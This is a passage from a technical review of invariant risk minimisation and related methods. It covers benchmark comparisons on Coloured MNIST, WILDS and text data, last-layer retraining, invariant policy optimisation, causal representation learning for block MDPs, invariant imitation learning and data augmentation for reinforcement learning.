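A validation set from the training environments contains the same spurious correlation as the training data. In the original Coloured MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of held-out training pictures, while one that uses only the digit is right on 75%. Choosing IRM's penalty weight $\lambda$ by validation accuracy therefore favours a value too small to stop the classifier from using colour. Leaving out one training environment at a time for validation doesn't solve this. With only two training environments, each run trains on one,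 so IRM has no second environment to compare it with. Colour may also still be a good predictor in the environment left out.

Choosing a method's settings with data from the test environment avoids the problem, but no such data exist in deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, and they limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test environment. They argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because any such rule is an assumption about how future environments relate to the training ones.

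One alternative is to measure invariance directly. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, propose a score that needs only the training environments. Let $q_\Phi(e,e')$ be the average label one would expect in environment $e$ if the relation between features and label were the one found in $e'$. The score is

$$Q_\Phi = \frac{\sum_{e,e'}\big(q_\Phi(e,e')-q_\Phi(e,e)\big)^2}{\sum_{e,e'}\big(q_{\text{id}}(e,e')-q_{\text{id}}(e,e)\big)^2}$$

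where $q_{\text{id}}$ is the same quantity for the raw input. ERM scores 1 and an ideal invariant representation scores 0. As Tang and Liu acknowledge, a representation that discards everything can also score 0, so the score has to be weighed against accuracy. It also compares only averages. In Coloured MNIST, both colours and both labels are about equally common in every environment, so the average label given colour is about one half whichever environment's relation is used. The numerator is then close to zero for colour too, even though colour is the unstable feature.

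Wang and colleagues learn $\lambda$ instead of setting it by hand, but the step sizes for the network that produces $\lambda$ must then be chosen to suit the task.

### Natural shifts and later comparisons

People often complain that DomainBed's tasks are artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would simply label a few. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten data sets whose environments are real hospitals, cameras, countries, users or periods of time. One has 203,029 pictures from 323 camera traps, and another has tissue slides from five hospitals. They worked with specialists in each field and kept only data sets in which the shift caused a large drop in performance. For example, a model that identified land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

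ERM did substantially worse under the shifted conditions on all ten data sets, and the existing remedies that Koh and colleagues tried did not close the gap. According to the summary in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, IRM was one of these remedies and had no consistent advantage over ERM.

Comparisons from 2026 show similar results. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 85.5% for Fishr. IRM trails ERM by six points on sketches, which accounts for more than half of its average deficit. GMoE scores highest, at 87.3%, but it divides the work among several subnetworks, so its lead may come more from its architecture than from any invariance criterion. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports IRM slightly ahead of ERM on a different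 task with four environments, with 79.1% against 78.6% on average and 72.9% against 71.1% in the worst environment.

Differences of this size mean little, because rerunning a method can change its result by more. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares the standard figures for the camera-trap data with new runs of the same methods. CORAL beats ERM in the standard figures (47.6% to 46.1%) but trails it in the new runs (41.6% to 49.0%).

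### Which shifts the benchmarks contain

Most of these data sets may not test what invariance is meant to fix. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a distinction, taken from the OoDBench+ benchmark, between diversity shifts, which bring inputs unlike those in training, and correlation shifts, which change or reverse a spurious correlation. Going from photographs to sketches is mainly a diversity shift, which IRM's penalty does not target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in every DomainBed data set except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes the pictures but probably not how they relate to their labels. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with deliberate spurious correlations, makes the same criticism of DomainBed and extends it to the satellite images in WILDS. The WILDS test images are several years newer than the training images, but the shift does not reverse the correlations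 seen in training.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to recognise unsuitable benchmarks. On many benchmarks, the models that are most accurate in the training environments are also the most accurate in the test environment, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. This pattern should not appear on a benchmark that penalises reliance on spurious features, because those features raise training accuracy and lower test accuracy.

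Suppose a classifier on Coloured MNIST goes by colour on a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of the pictures and by the digit on the rest. In training, colour is right 85% of the time on average and the digit 75%, so the classifier's accuracy in per cent is $75 + 10q$. In the usual test environment, colour is right 10% of the time and accuracy is $75 - 65q$, so more reliance on colour means better training results and worse test results. If colour were instead right 80% of the time in the test environment, it would still be less reliable than in training, but test accuracy would be $75 + 5q$ and a classifier that used only colour would rank first. In this example, a shift exposes the shortcut only if it makes colour less reliable than the digit.

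In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues derive general conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and report that most leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line. In a later version, they identify a few suitable data sets and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt existing correlations.

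This weakens the case against IRM but is not evidence for it. If the test shifts in a benchmark resemble those a user expects, ERM's good results are still a reason to use it. But overall accuracy can hide failures on part of the test data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy in the training environments do worse. They report that some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. A search for this property could pick out some examples by chance, so it matters that they describe the groups as semantically coherent.

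### Tests with a known shortcut

Invariant methods have a clearer advantage when researchers add a strong spurious correlation to the training data and reverse it in the test environment, but even then the gains can be small. In medical prediction tasks, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant improvements over ERM only when the spurious correlation was so extreme that ERM did worse than chance. The improved models were still much less accurate than an ideal model that ignored the correlation.

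The results for text are better. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, by Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, tests whether the origin of a shortcut affects IRM's ability to remove it. They used three data sets: book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and film descriptions labelled thriller or romance. They created a shortcut in each data set in three ways:

- **Label-generated:** the label determines an inserted word. In the book reviews, "moon" or "sun" appears before common words such as "the". It matches the label in 70% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test environment.
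- **Confounding:** a hidden random variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misreports this variable in 1% and 10% of training cases and in every test case.
- **Selection bias:** the researchers discard examples until some existing feature, such as the length of a film description, goes with the label in 70% and 90% of training cases. In the test set it never does.

The pretrained language model DistilBERT turned each text into 768 numbers. ERM and IRMv1 each trained just a linear classifier on those numbers, so they differed only in their training objective. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with ERM first and IRM second.

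| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM was ahead in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On held-out data from the training environments, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points behind. Its test accuracy tended to rise as the shortcut's strength differed more between the two training environments. When the strength did not differ, IRM behaved like ERM.

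Two further tests used less artificial shortcuts. In the first, classifiers had to tell two professions apart, such as physician and nurse, using biographies from a collection of 397,000. The person's gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. IRM was more accurate than ERM on every pair, but for attorneys and paralegals it reached only 47.1%, still below chance, compared with 8.4% for ERM.

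In the second test, the researchers inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. When the name pointed to the wrong answer, ERM's accuracy was 57.4% and IRM's was 67.1% with $\lambda = 100$. But on reviews with no inserted name, IRM was about four points less accurate than ERM. Across all test reviews, IRM's accuracy was 70.4% and ERM's was 73.9%. A smaller penalty, $\lambda = 10$, raised IRM's overall accuracy to 74.5% but removed less of the reliance on names.

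There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. For the nine main comparisons, Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ because it most often gave the best or nearly the best accuracy in the reversed test environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject this kind of choice, and ERM has no comparable setting to adjust. Grunenwald and colleagues also write that IRM consistently beat ERM in the search for $\lambda$, but in their figures for confounding, ERM was ahead on all three data sets at all four levels of label noise. For news articles without label noise, ERM's accuracy was 87.5%, against 84.5% for the best version of IRM. These figures are averages over several strengths of the shortcut, which may explain part of the conflict with the main results.

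The environments were also designed to expose the shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* summarises an earlier study of sentence pairs, which found that IRM helped more when the environments were built to differ in a known bias than when they were natural genres of text.

### What ordinary training already learns

In the text experiments, IRM left the features fixed and changed only how much weight the final layer gave them, which was enough to make the classifier much more robust. Similarly, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks trained by ERM on images often learn the useful features even when their predictions depend heavily on spurious ones.

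Their first evidence comes from Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' pictures of birds on matching and mismatching backgrounds. They trained a network on a version with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. On ordinary test pictures, its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy for the combination of bird and background it classified worst, was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, this rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions when the two conflicted.

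The remedy, deep feature reweighting, has two steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the data.
2. Discard the final layer and fit a new one, by logistic regression, to a small data set in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.

In the balanced data the background no longer predicts the bird, so the new layer should give the background little weight. These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent.

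| Data set | ERM | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Retraining the last layer does about as well as group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data. Average accuracy is 0.7 to 4.9 points lower than with ERM. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly the weights given to the features, not the features themselves. The same is true of the regression example from earlier sections, where ERM has access to $X_1$ but gives it a weight of only 1/16. If this holds more widely, it is often unnecessary to retrain a whole representation to make it invariant.

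However, building the balanced data set requires someone to identify the spurious feature, label it, and find examples that break the correlation. IRM needs only environment labels, at least in principle. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all competing methods already use group labels to choose their settings, and that such data are better used to train the last layer. They also cite later work that replaces the balanced set with held-out training examples, giving more weight to those with a high loss.

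Reweighting also cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half, and the network had to tell cars from trucks. When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of training pictures, a new final layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone. When it matched in every picture, the new layer did much worse.

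### Larger pretrained models

Retraining the last layer also helps networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, but less completely. These networks tend to classify images by texture when it conflicts with shape, and a standard one classified by shape in 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%, so the features themselves do matter for texture. Kirichenko and colleagues saw similar improvements with a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, but retraining did not help it on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

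In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large data sets guarantees good performance in deployment. The experiments described here do not establish whether such training makes invariant methods unnecessary for current language models. Grunenwald and colleagues used DistilBERT, which has about 66 million parameters, and kept all of them fixed. They warn that IRM may behave differently when training can change the whole model.

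## Policies that are optimal in every training environment

An agent's actions usually affect what it observes next, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next photograph it receives. The agent's return also depends on its whole sequence of actions. Sonar and colleagues extended IRM's condition to this setting with a method called Invariant Policy Optimisation (IPO). Other researchers have looked for invariance in the environment's workings or in experts' behaviour, or have enforced it by altering the images the agent sees.

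### The definition

As with predictors, a representation $\Phi$ turns the observation into features. An action rule $\pi$ then turns the features into an action or into probabilities of actions. An invariant policy is a representation with one action rule on top of it that earns the highest return attainable with that representation in every environment considered. IPO looks for the one with the highest total return:

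$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} J^e(\pi \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar\pi} J^e(\bar\pi \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

Finding a policy that is optimal in every training environment is IRM's problem with return in place of risk. The returns may differ between environments. A robot gets a lower return in a building with longer corridors, but its policy is still invariant if it is optimal in both buildings.

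### What is different about actions

A policy only has to choose the best action, so it can be optimal in every training environment while relying on a spurious correlation that IRM would detect. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for choosing the correct door out of two. A sensor points to the correct door 75% of the time in every environment. A lamp marks the correct door 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in a new one. The lamp's errors are independent of the sensor's. These percentages match those in Coloured MNIST, where the digit corresponds to the sensor and the colour to the lamp.

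In both training environments the lamp is more reliable than the sensor, so following the lamp whenever the two disagree is optimal in both, which makes it an invariant policy. Its total return is 1.7, against 1.5 for following the sensor, so IPO would choose it, but it would earn only 0.1 in the new environment. IRM would reject the lamp because a classifier has to output a probability, and the right probability differs between the training environments, even though the door with the lamp is the better choice in both. Comparing the rewards would also reveal the problem, since following the lamp earns 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other.

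The constraint also doesn't change which policies are best if some policy can earn the maximum return in every training environment from the full observation. A policy then maximizes the total return exactly when it maximizes the return in each environment, so ordinary training on pooled experience has the same best solutions as IPO. In the regression example, the constraint mattered because no rule based on both inputs was best in both environments. In the key-fetching task, a policy can learn one routine for red keys and another for green ones. This policy is optimal in both training environments, but it may do anything with a grey key.

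A policy also determines which situations the agent encounters. A robot that always passes an obstacle on the left gets no experience of the right side. Its policy could choose terrible actions there without lowering its return in any training environment, and the fault would appear only when something blocked the left side. Several actions may also be equally good in training, so two invariant policies can behave differently elsewhere.

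Sonar and colleagues define IPO for policies without memory, and add that memory can be treated as part of the observation. But a policy with memory may be able to tell from its first few steps which environment it is in, like the robot on the slippery floor. It can then use a separate routine in each environment and be close to optimal in all of them. Whether it copes with a new floor depends on whether it has learned a general relation between grip and gait or only which gait suits each training floor.

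### Invariant Policy Optimisation

IPO uses the game from Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues' version of IRM, but each training environment has an action rule instead of a classifier. The agent always acts on the average of these rules. If it chooses from a list of actions, each rule scores every action, and IPO averages the scores before converting them into probabilities. For example, if the only actions are left and right, and one rule gives left a probability of 90% and the other 50%, the averaged policy goes left 75% of the time. For continuous actions such as forces, each rule gives a mean and a standard deviation, and IPO averages the means and the standard deviations separately.

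Training repeats these steps:

1. Optionally, update $\Phi$ to raise the averaged policy's total return over all training environments.
2. Take the environments in turn. For each one, update only its own rule, so as to raise the averaged policy's return in that environment.
3. Recompute the average after each update.

Sonar and colleagues make the updates with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. PPO runs the current policy for a while, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. It also limits how far each update can change the policy.

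According to Sonar and colleagues, the theorem that the game's equilibria are exactly the invariant solutions carries over under mild technical assumptions. The proof relies on each player being able to move the average anywhere by choosing a suitable rule of its own. This works for scores and means, which can take any value, but not for standard deviations, which cannot be negative. PPO also improves each rule only a little at a time, so training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

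In most of their experiments, Sonar and colleagues fixed $\Phi$ as the identity, which passes on the whole observation. They argue that the action rule itself can then learn to ignore colour, and they found no significant benefit from updating $\Phi$. It can, but the constraint does not favour this if treating red and green keys separately is just as good. In that case, the method has the same best solutions as pooled training, so any advantage must come from the path training takes through the possible policies.

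### The three experiments

The first experiment uses the linear-quadratic regulator, a control problem with a known optimal solution. The system has 20 state variables, which change according to $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t$, and the agent tries to keep both the state and its actions small. It sees 20 readings that contain the full state in the same form in every environment, and up to 2,000 distractors, which are also linear mixtures of the state but are mixed differently in each environment. The policy is a matrix $K$ that turns the readings and distractors into actions, $a_t = Ko_t$.

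The distractors carry information about the state, so a policy can use them successfully in training. But the same weights give wrong actions when the mixing changes. The table shows the average cost in a new environment over ten runs, where lower is better. The columns give the number of training environments and distractors.

| Method | 2 env., 1,000 | 5 env., 1,000 | 10 env., 1,000 | 5 env., 100 | 5 env., 2,000 |
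|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pooled cost | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 | 46.3 | 94.7 |
| The same with a two-layer policy | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 | 36.3 | 79.1 |
| IPO, fixed representation | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 | 42.5 | 59.4 |
| IPO, trained representation | 71.3 | 53.9 | 45.3 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Ideal policy that sees the state | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

IPO did best with 500 or more distractors, but the two-layer policy had the lowest cost with 100. That policy is a baseline that writes $K$ as a product of two matrices, with 200 intermediate values between the readings and the 20 actions. Earlier work found that the extra layer makes training favour policies that depend less on the distractors.

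Counting equations shows that invariance alone cannot explain these results. With 1,000 distractors, each action is a weighted sum of 1,020 readings. To respond ideally to all 20 state variables in one environment, a policy's weights must satisfy 20 equations. It therefore takes 51 environments to determine the weights fully, and ten environments leave 820 degrees of freedom. Infinitely many policies are optimal in all ten training environments, and nearly all of them use the distractors. Even with 100 distractors, determining the weights would take six environments. Pooled gradient descent has the same perfect solutions as IPO, so the differences in the table reflect which of these solutions each procedure approaches, and how closely.

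In the second experiment, a robot on a 5-by-5 grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It earns $1 - 0.9t/250$ for reaching the goal after $t$ steps, and nothing if it doesn't get there within 250 steps. Training used 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green, and the test used 50 layouts with grey keys. The software encodes red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so Sonar and colleagues chose grey as the colour furthest from the other two.

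| Method | Red keys | Green keys | Grey keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on pooled experience | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
| IPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

An average of 0.94 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 17 steps. Both methods did equally well in training, which fits the argument that the constraint does not distinguish them here. IPO's advantage with grey keys is only about 1.3 times its standard error over ten runs, although IPO's results varied much less between runs than PPO's. IPO also used half PPO's learning rate, which may account for part of the difference. Grey was the only new colour tested.

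The third experiment changes the consequences of actions. A simulated hook has to open doors that vary in size, weight and handle position. Hinge friction was 0 or 0.1 in training and between 1.1 and 1.5 in the test. These are the percentages of 100 test doors opened, averaged over five runs.

| Friction | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on pooled experience | 96.6 | 94.0 | 89.8 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
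| IPO | 99.0 | 96.0 | 93.8 | 87.4 | 81.0 |

IPO was ahead by 2.0 to 4.0 points, but at the highest friction the standard deviations were about 13 points. The policies' behaviour is more informative. In three of five runs, PPO learned to move the door with the outside of the hook, which works when the hinge is loose but less reliably when it is stiff. It hooked the handle in one run and mixed the two techniques in the other. IPO hooked the handle in all five runs. Both techniques can open a loose door, so it is unclear why alternating updates should favour the more reliable one, and five runs are too few to be sure that they do. Sonar and colleagues leave guarantees for new environments to future work.

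### Keeping only the causes of return

One can also look for invariance in how the world works before training a policy. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) does this for environments that differ only in what the agent observes. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In a block MDP, the agent sees an observation instead of the state. The environments share the same hidden states, transitions and rewards, but each has its own function $q_e$ that turns states into observations. Every observation must identify a single hidden state, whichever environment it comes from. Moving a robot's camera fits this description, as long as the new position doesn't hide anything relevant to the task.

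The goal is a representation that merges all observations that are equivalent for the task. Two states are equivalent if, for every action, they have the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent states. This relation is called bisimulation. For a robot that washes dishes, two kitchens with the same dishes in the same places are equivalent even if the wallpaper differs.

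Zhang and colleagues prove that it is enough for a representation to keep the variables that determine the reward and all their ancestors in the causal graph. The direct causes of the reward are not enough, because an agent has to maximise its return over many steps. In CartPole, for example, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward. Later rewards also depend on whether the pole is at rest or falling fast, so the representation must include the velocities too. The theorem assumes that each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable and that the variables do not influence one another within a time step.

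If the variables are known and the relations are linear, ICP can find the ancestors. The algorithm first looks for the causes of the reward, then for the causes of those causes, and stops when it finds no new variables. In a test with three variables, the third was a noisy copy of the second's previous value and influenced no other variable. Data from three environments were enough for the algorithm to drop it. When Zhang and colleagues set the third variable to new values, a predictor based on the other two was unaffected, while the errors of a least-squares predictor that used all three grew without limit. As before, the number of subsets to test grows exponentially with the number of variables.

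For images, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network instead. One encoder, $\phi$, extracts the shared features, and another extracts whatever is specific to the environment. The objective to minimise is

$$J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H(C(\phi))$$

The term $J_D$ is the error in predicting the next observation from both sets of features, and $J_R$ is the error in predicting the reward from the shared features alone. $C$ is a classifier that predicts the environment from the shared features. Its entropy $H$ is high when its prediction is uncertain, so the last term favors shared features that carry little information about the environment. The weights $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ are set by hand.

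The last term is a form of domain-adversarial training and has the same weakness. If the agent visits some relevant states more often in one training environment than in another, the classifier can use the difference to identify the environment, and the objective then favours discarding relevant information.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the error in a policy's estimated value. Let $J_R^\infty$ and $J_D^\infty$ be the largest errors in the predicted reward and the predicted next features, let $L$ limit how fast the value can change with the features, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. The error is then at most

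$$\frac{J_R^\infty + \gamma L J_D^\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the predicted reward can add up to an error of 1 in the value. The bound also uses the largest error over all observations, including those from new environments, so it is small only if the representation already generalises.

In simulations with two training environments, the method predicted the motion of a running robot against new background colours better than a model trained on pooled data. IRM's error started much higher and fell slowly, and Zhang and colleagues describe IRM as very brittle to tune. They also trained a policy to swing up a pole on a cart. The policy observed the true state with a little noise, plus an exact copy of that state multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. When the factor was 3 at test time, the method's gap between training and test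 returns was much smaller than that of pooled training or IRM. A low training return can also make this gap small, so the test return is the better measure.

Sonar and colleagues object that this route requires modeling everything that happens in the environment, and argue that finding the causes of successful actions may be much simpler. But the shared model constrains more than which action is best. In the two-door example, a model of rewards would have to account for the lamp's changing reliability, which IPO's constraint does not capture.

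### Imitating experts across environments

In medicine and some other fields, letting an agent experiment is too dangerous and nobody has written down a reward. The agent can still learn from records of what experts did. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from the observation. Like any other classifier, this one can pick up spurious correlations. Small mistakes can also lead the agent into situations that the expert never met. If there is a 1% chance of this at each step, the chance that it happens at least once in 100 steps is about 63%.

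Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, address both problems using records from at least two environments. They assume that each observation combines a shared state, which the expert acts on, with noise variables specific to the environment. The expert's rule must be the same everywhere, and no unrecorded variable may influence the expert's actions. Training combines five aims:

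- The shared features should not reveal which environment they came from.
- The shared features and the noise features together should predict the next observation.
- The two sets of features should have as little information in common as possible.
- The action rule should reproduce the expert's actions from the shared features alone.
- The predicted result of the agent's action should resemble situations that the expert visited.

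The last aim uses an energy function, a network trained to give low values to observations like the expert's and high values to others.

In their main medical test, Bica and colleagues tried to predict from intensive-care records when clinicians put a patient on a ventilator. They used two training environments and one test environment, each with 2,000 patient histories. They added a variable that agreed with the clinicians' action 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% in the test. A policy could therefore do well in training by doing the opposite of what this variable indicated, but in the test this would match the clinicians' action only 20% of the time.

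| Method | Agreement with clinicians | With the IRMv1 penalty added |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Cloning with a penalty on implied rewards (RCAL) | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| Matching the expert's distribution (ValueDICE) | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| Energy-based matching (EDM) | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| Invariant causal imitation | 85.5% | – |

The IRMv1 penalty helped slightly in one case and hurt in three. Invariant causal imitation beat the best alternative by 6.1 points. But behaviour cloning was still right far more than 20% of the time, so it did not rely mainly on the added variable. The test measures agreement with clinicians, not whether patients recovered. Bica and colleagues warn that a policy that imitates flawed experts will repeat their mistakes.

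They also tested the method on four simulated control tasks and video games, with 1 to 20 demonstrations per training environment. It consistently earned higher returns in the test environment than the alternatives. Adding the IRMv1 penalty to those alternatives generally made training less stable without improving the results. In the game BeamRider, the training images were rotated 10 degrees to the left or right, and the test images were not rotated. This is one of the easier kinds of shift because the test condition lies midway between the two training conditions.

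### Altering the observations

All of these methods need data from at least two environments. Data augmentation creates variation between environments artificially by cropping the images the agent sees, changing their colours or mixing in other images. As with image classifiers, someone must know which changes are irrelevant, but a change that is irrelevant to a classifier can matter for a policy. For example, flipping a picture of a cow left to right doesn't change its label, but flipping a game's screen may change the best action from "left" to "right".

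In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (RAD), researchers simply trained the agent on altered pictures. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can go wrong with PPO. PPO learns from actions that an earlier version of the policy chose, so it weights each action by how much its probability has changed:

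$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,\hat A(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the picture and $\hat A$ estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average. Before any update, the ratio should be 1. Naive augmentation replaces $s$ with an altered picture $f(s)$ in the numerator but not in the denominator. If the policy gives an action a probability of 50% on the original picture but 5% on the altered one, the ratio starts at 0.1. PPO then treats the effect of the alteration as a change in the policy.

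Raileanu and colleagues keep the original pictures in the main objective and add a penalty for responding differently to the altered ones. Their method, data-regularised actor-critic (DrAC), maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\Big(D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\big] + \big(V(s)-V(f(s))\big)^2\Big)$$

averaged over pictures and alterations. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are equal. $V$ is the agent's estimate of its future return, and $\alpha_r$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike IPO's constraint, this penalty directly discourages separate routines for red and green keys, and it can cover grey ones if $f$ produces them. A policy that ignores its observations also has zero penalty, so the first term still has to make the policy useful.

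Raileanu and colleagues tested this on the 16 Procgen games. The table gives average returns as a percentage of PPO's, over ten runs.

| Method | Training levels | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Training on altered pictures (RAD) | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| Penalty on changed actions and values (DrAC) | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| Penalty on changed actions only | 117.7 | 126.6 |
| DrAC, alteration chosen during training | 118.9 | 139.7 |
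| DrAC, alteration chosen at random | 99.5 | 103.4 |

Except in the last two rows, the results use the best of eight augmentations for each game. Most of the improvement on new levels comes from augmentation itself, and DrAC's lead over RAD is modest relative to the reported standard deviations of about 10. The gap was much larger with unsuitable augmentations. In Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, naive training on grey or randomly filtered images did far worse than no augmentation, while DrAC did about as well as PPO or better.

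The choice of alteration matters more than the penalty, since choosing at random loses nearly all of the benefit. The automatic version of DrAC tries all eight alterations and increasingly uses those followed by high returns. It uses only training levels, so it avoids the main difficulty in choosing IRM's penalty weight, which was the need for data from the test environment. The resulting policies are still only partly invariant, because their action probabilities shift when only the background of a picture changes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before and after the change, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for the automatic version of DrAC.

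Under some conditions, merely training on altered pictures also makes a policy invariant. Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analyse methods in which a second network, the critic, estimates the return of each action and the policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. If the critic rates actions the same for the original and the altered picture, the policy's training loss contains the hidden term

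$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big]$$

which pulls the policy's responses to all versions of a picture towards the same target. Until the critic has learned this, the policy has no common target. The hidden term also has the two distributions in the opposite order from DrAC's penalty, which encourages more random actions and, in Hu and colleagues' experience, makes training less stable. They therefore recommend an explicit penalty as well.

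In a simulated running task, adding the penalty reduced the average divergence between the policy's responses to two altered versions of the same picture from 0.29 to 0.10. Hu and colleagues then trained agents on plain backgrounds mixed with other images and tested them on video backgrounds. Their full method, which also limits how quickly the critic's estimates change with the strength of an alteration, had an average return of 547 over five tasks, compared with 475 for SVEA, an established method that trains the critic on altered pictures without an explicit penalty on the policy. The full method had a higher return on every task, but on some the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

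### What researchers use for robots

Recent work on visual distractors mostly relies on augmentation. *DeGuV* (2025), which trains simulated robot arms, describes it as the well-explored approach, and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a standard way to enforce invariance to irrelevant visual changes. One practical reason is that augmentation needs only one training environment, while IPO and the methods of Zhang and Bica need more than one to compare. The usual test provides only one. In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), for example, the agent trains in a single fixed environment and is then tested on new backgrounds and colours. Its baselines include SVEA and three other augmentation-based methods.

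The benefit extends to physical robots. *Augmentron* (2026) compares policies trained only on real data with policies trained on half real and half augmented data, using the same total amount of data and the same training schedule. The tasks were placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and inserting an object into a vase. These are the success rates over 150 attempts per condition.

| Test condition | Real data only | Half augmented |
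|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Distracting objects | 18.0% | 45.3% |
| Changed workspace | 50.7% | 67.3% |

The improvement with distracting objects ranged from 20 to 36 points across the three tasks, which is too large to be due to chance. But the robots still failed more than half the time in that condition, so the policies were far from invariant.

As in Procgen, the type of alteration matters. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) reports that randomly changing colours reduced the average performance gap to 0.1 when the lighting changed in brightness or colour. With shadows, the gap was 0.33, compared with less than 0.1 for methods that overlay other images. With new backgrounds or distracting objects, changing colours reduced the gap only from 0.6 to 0.55, because a new object changes more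 than the colours in a scene.

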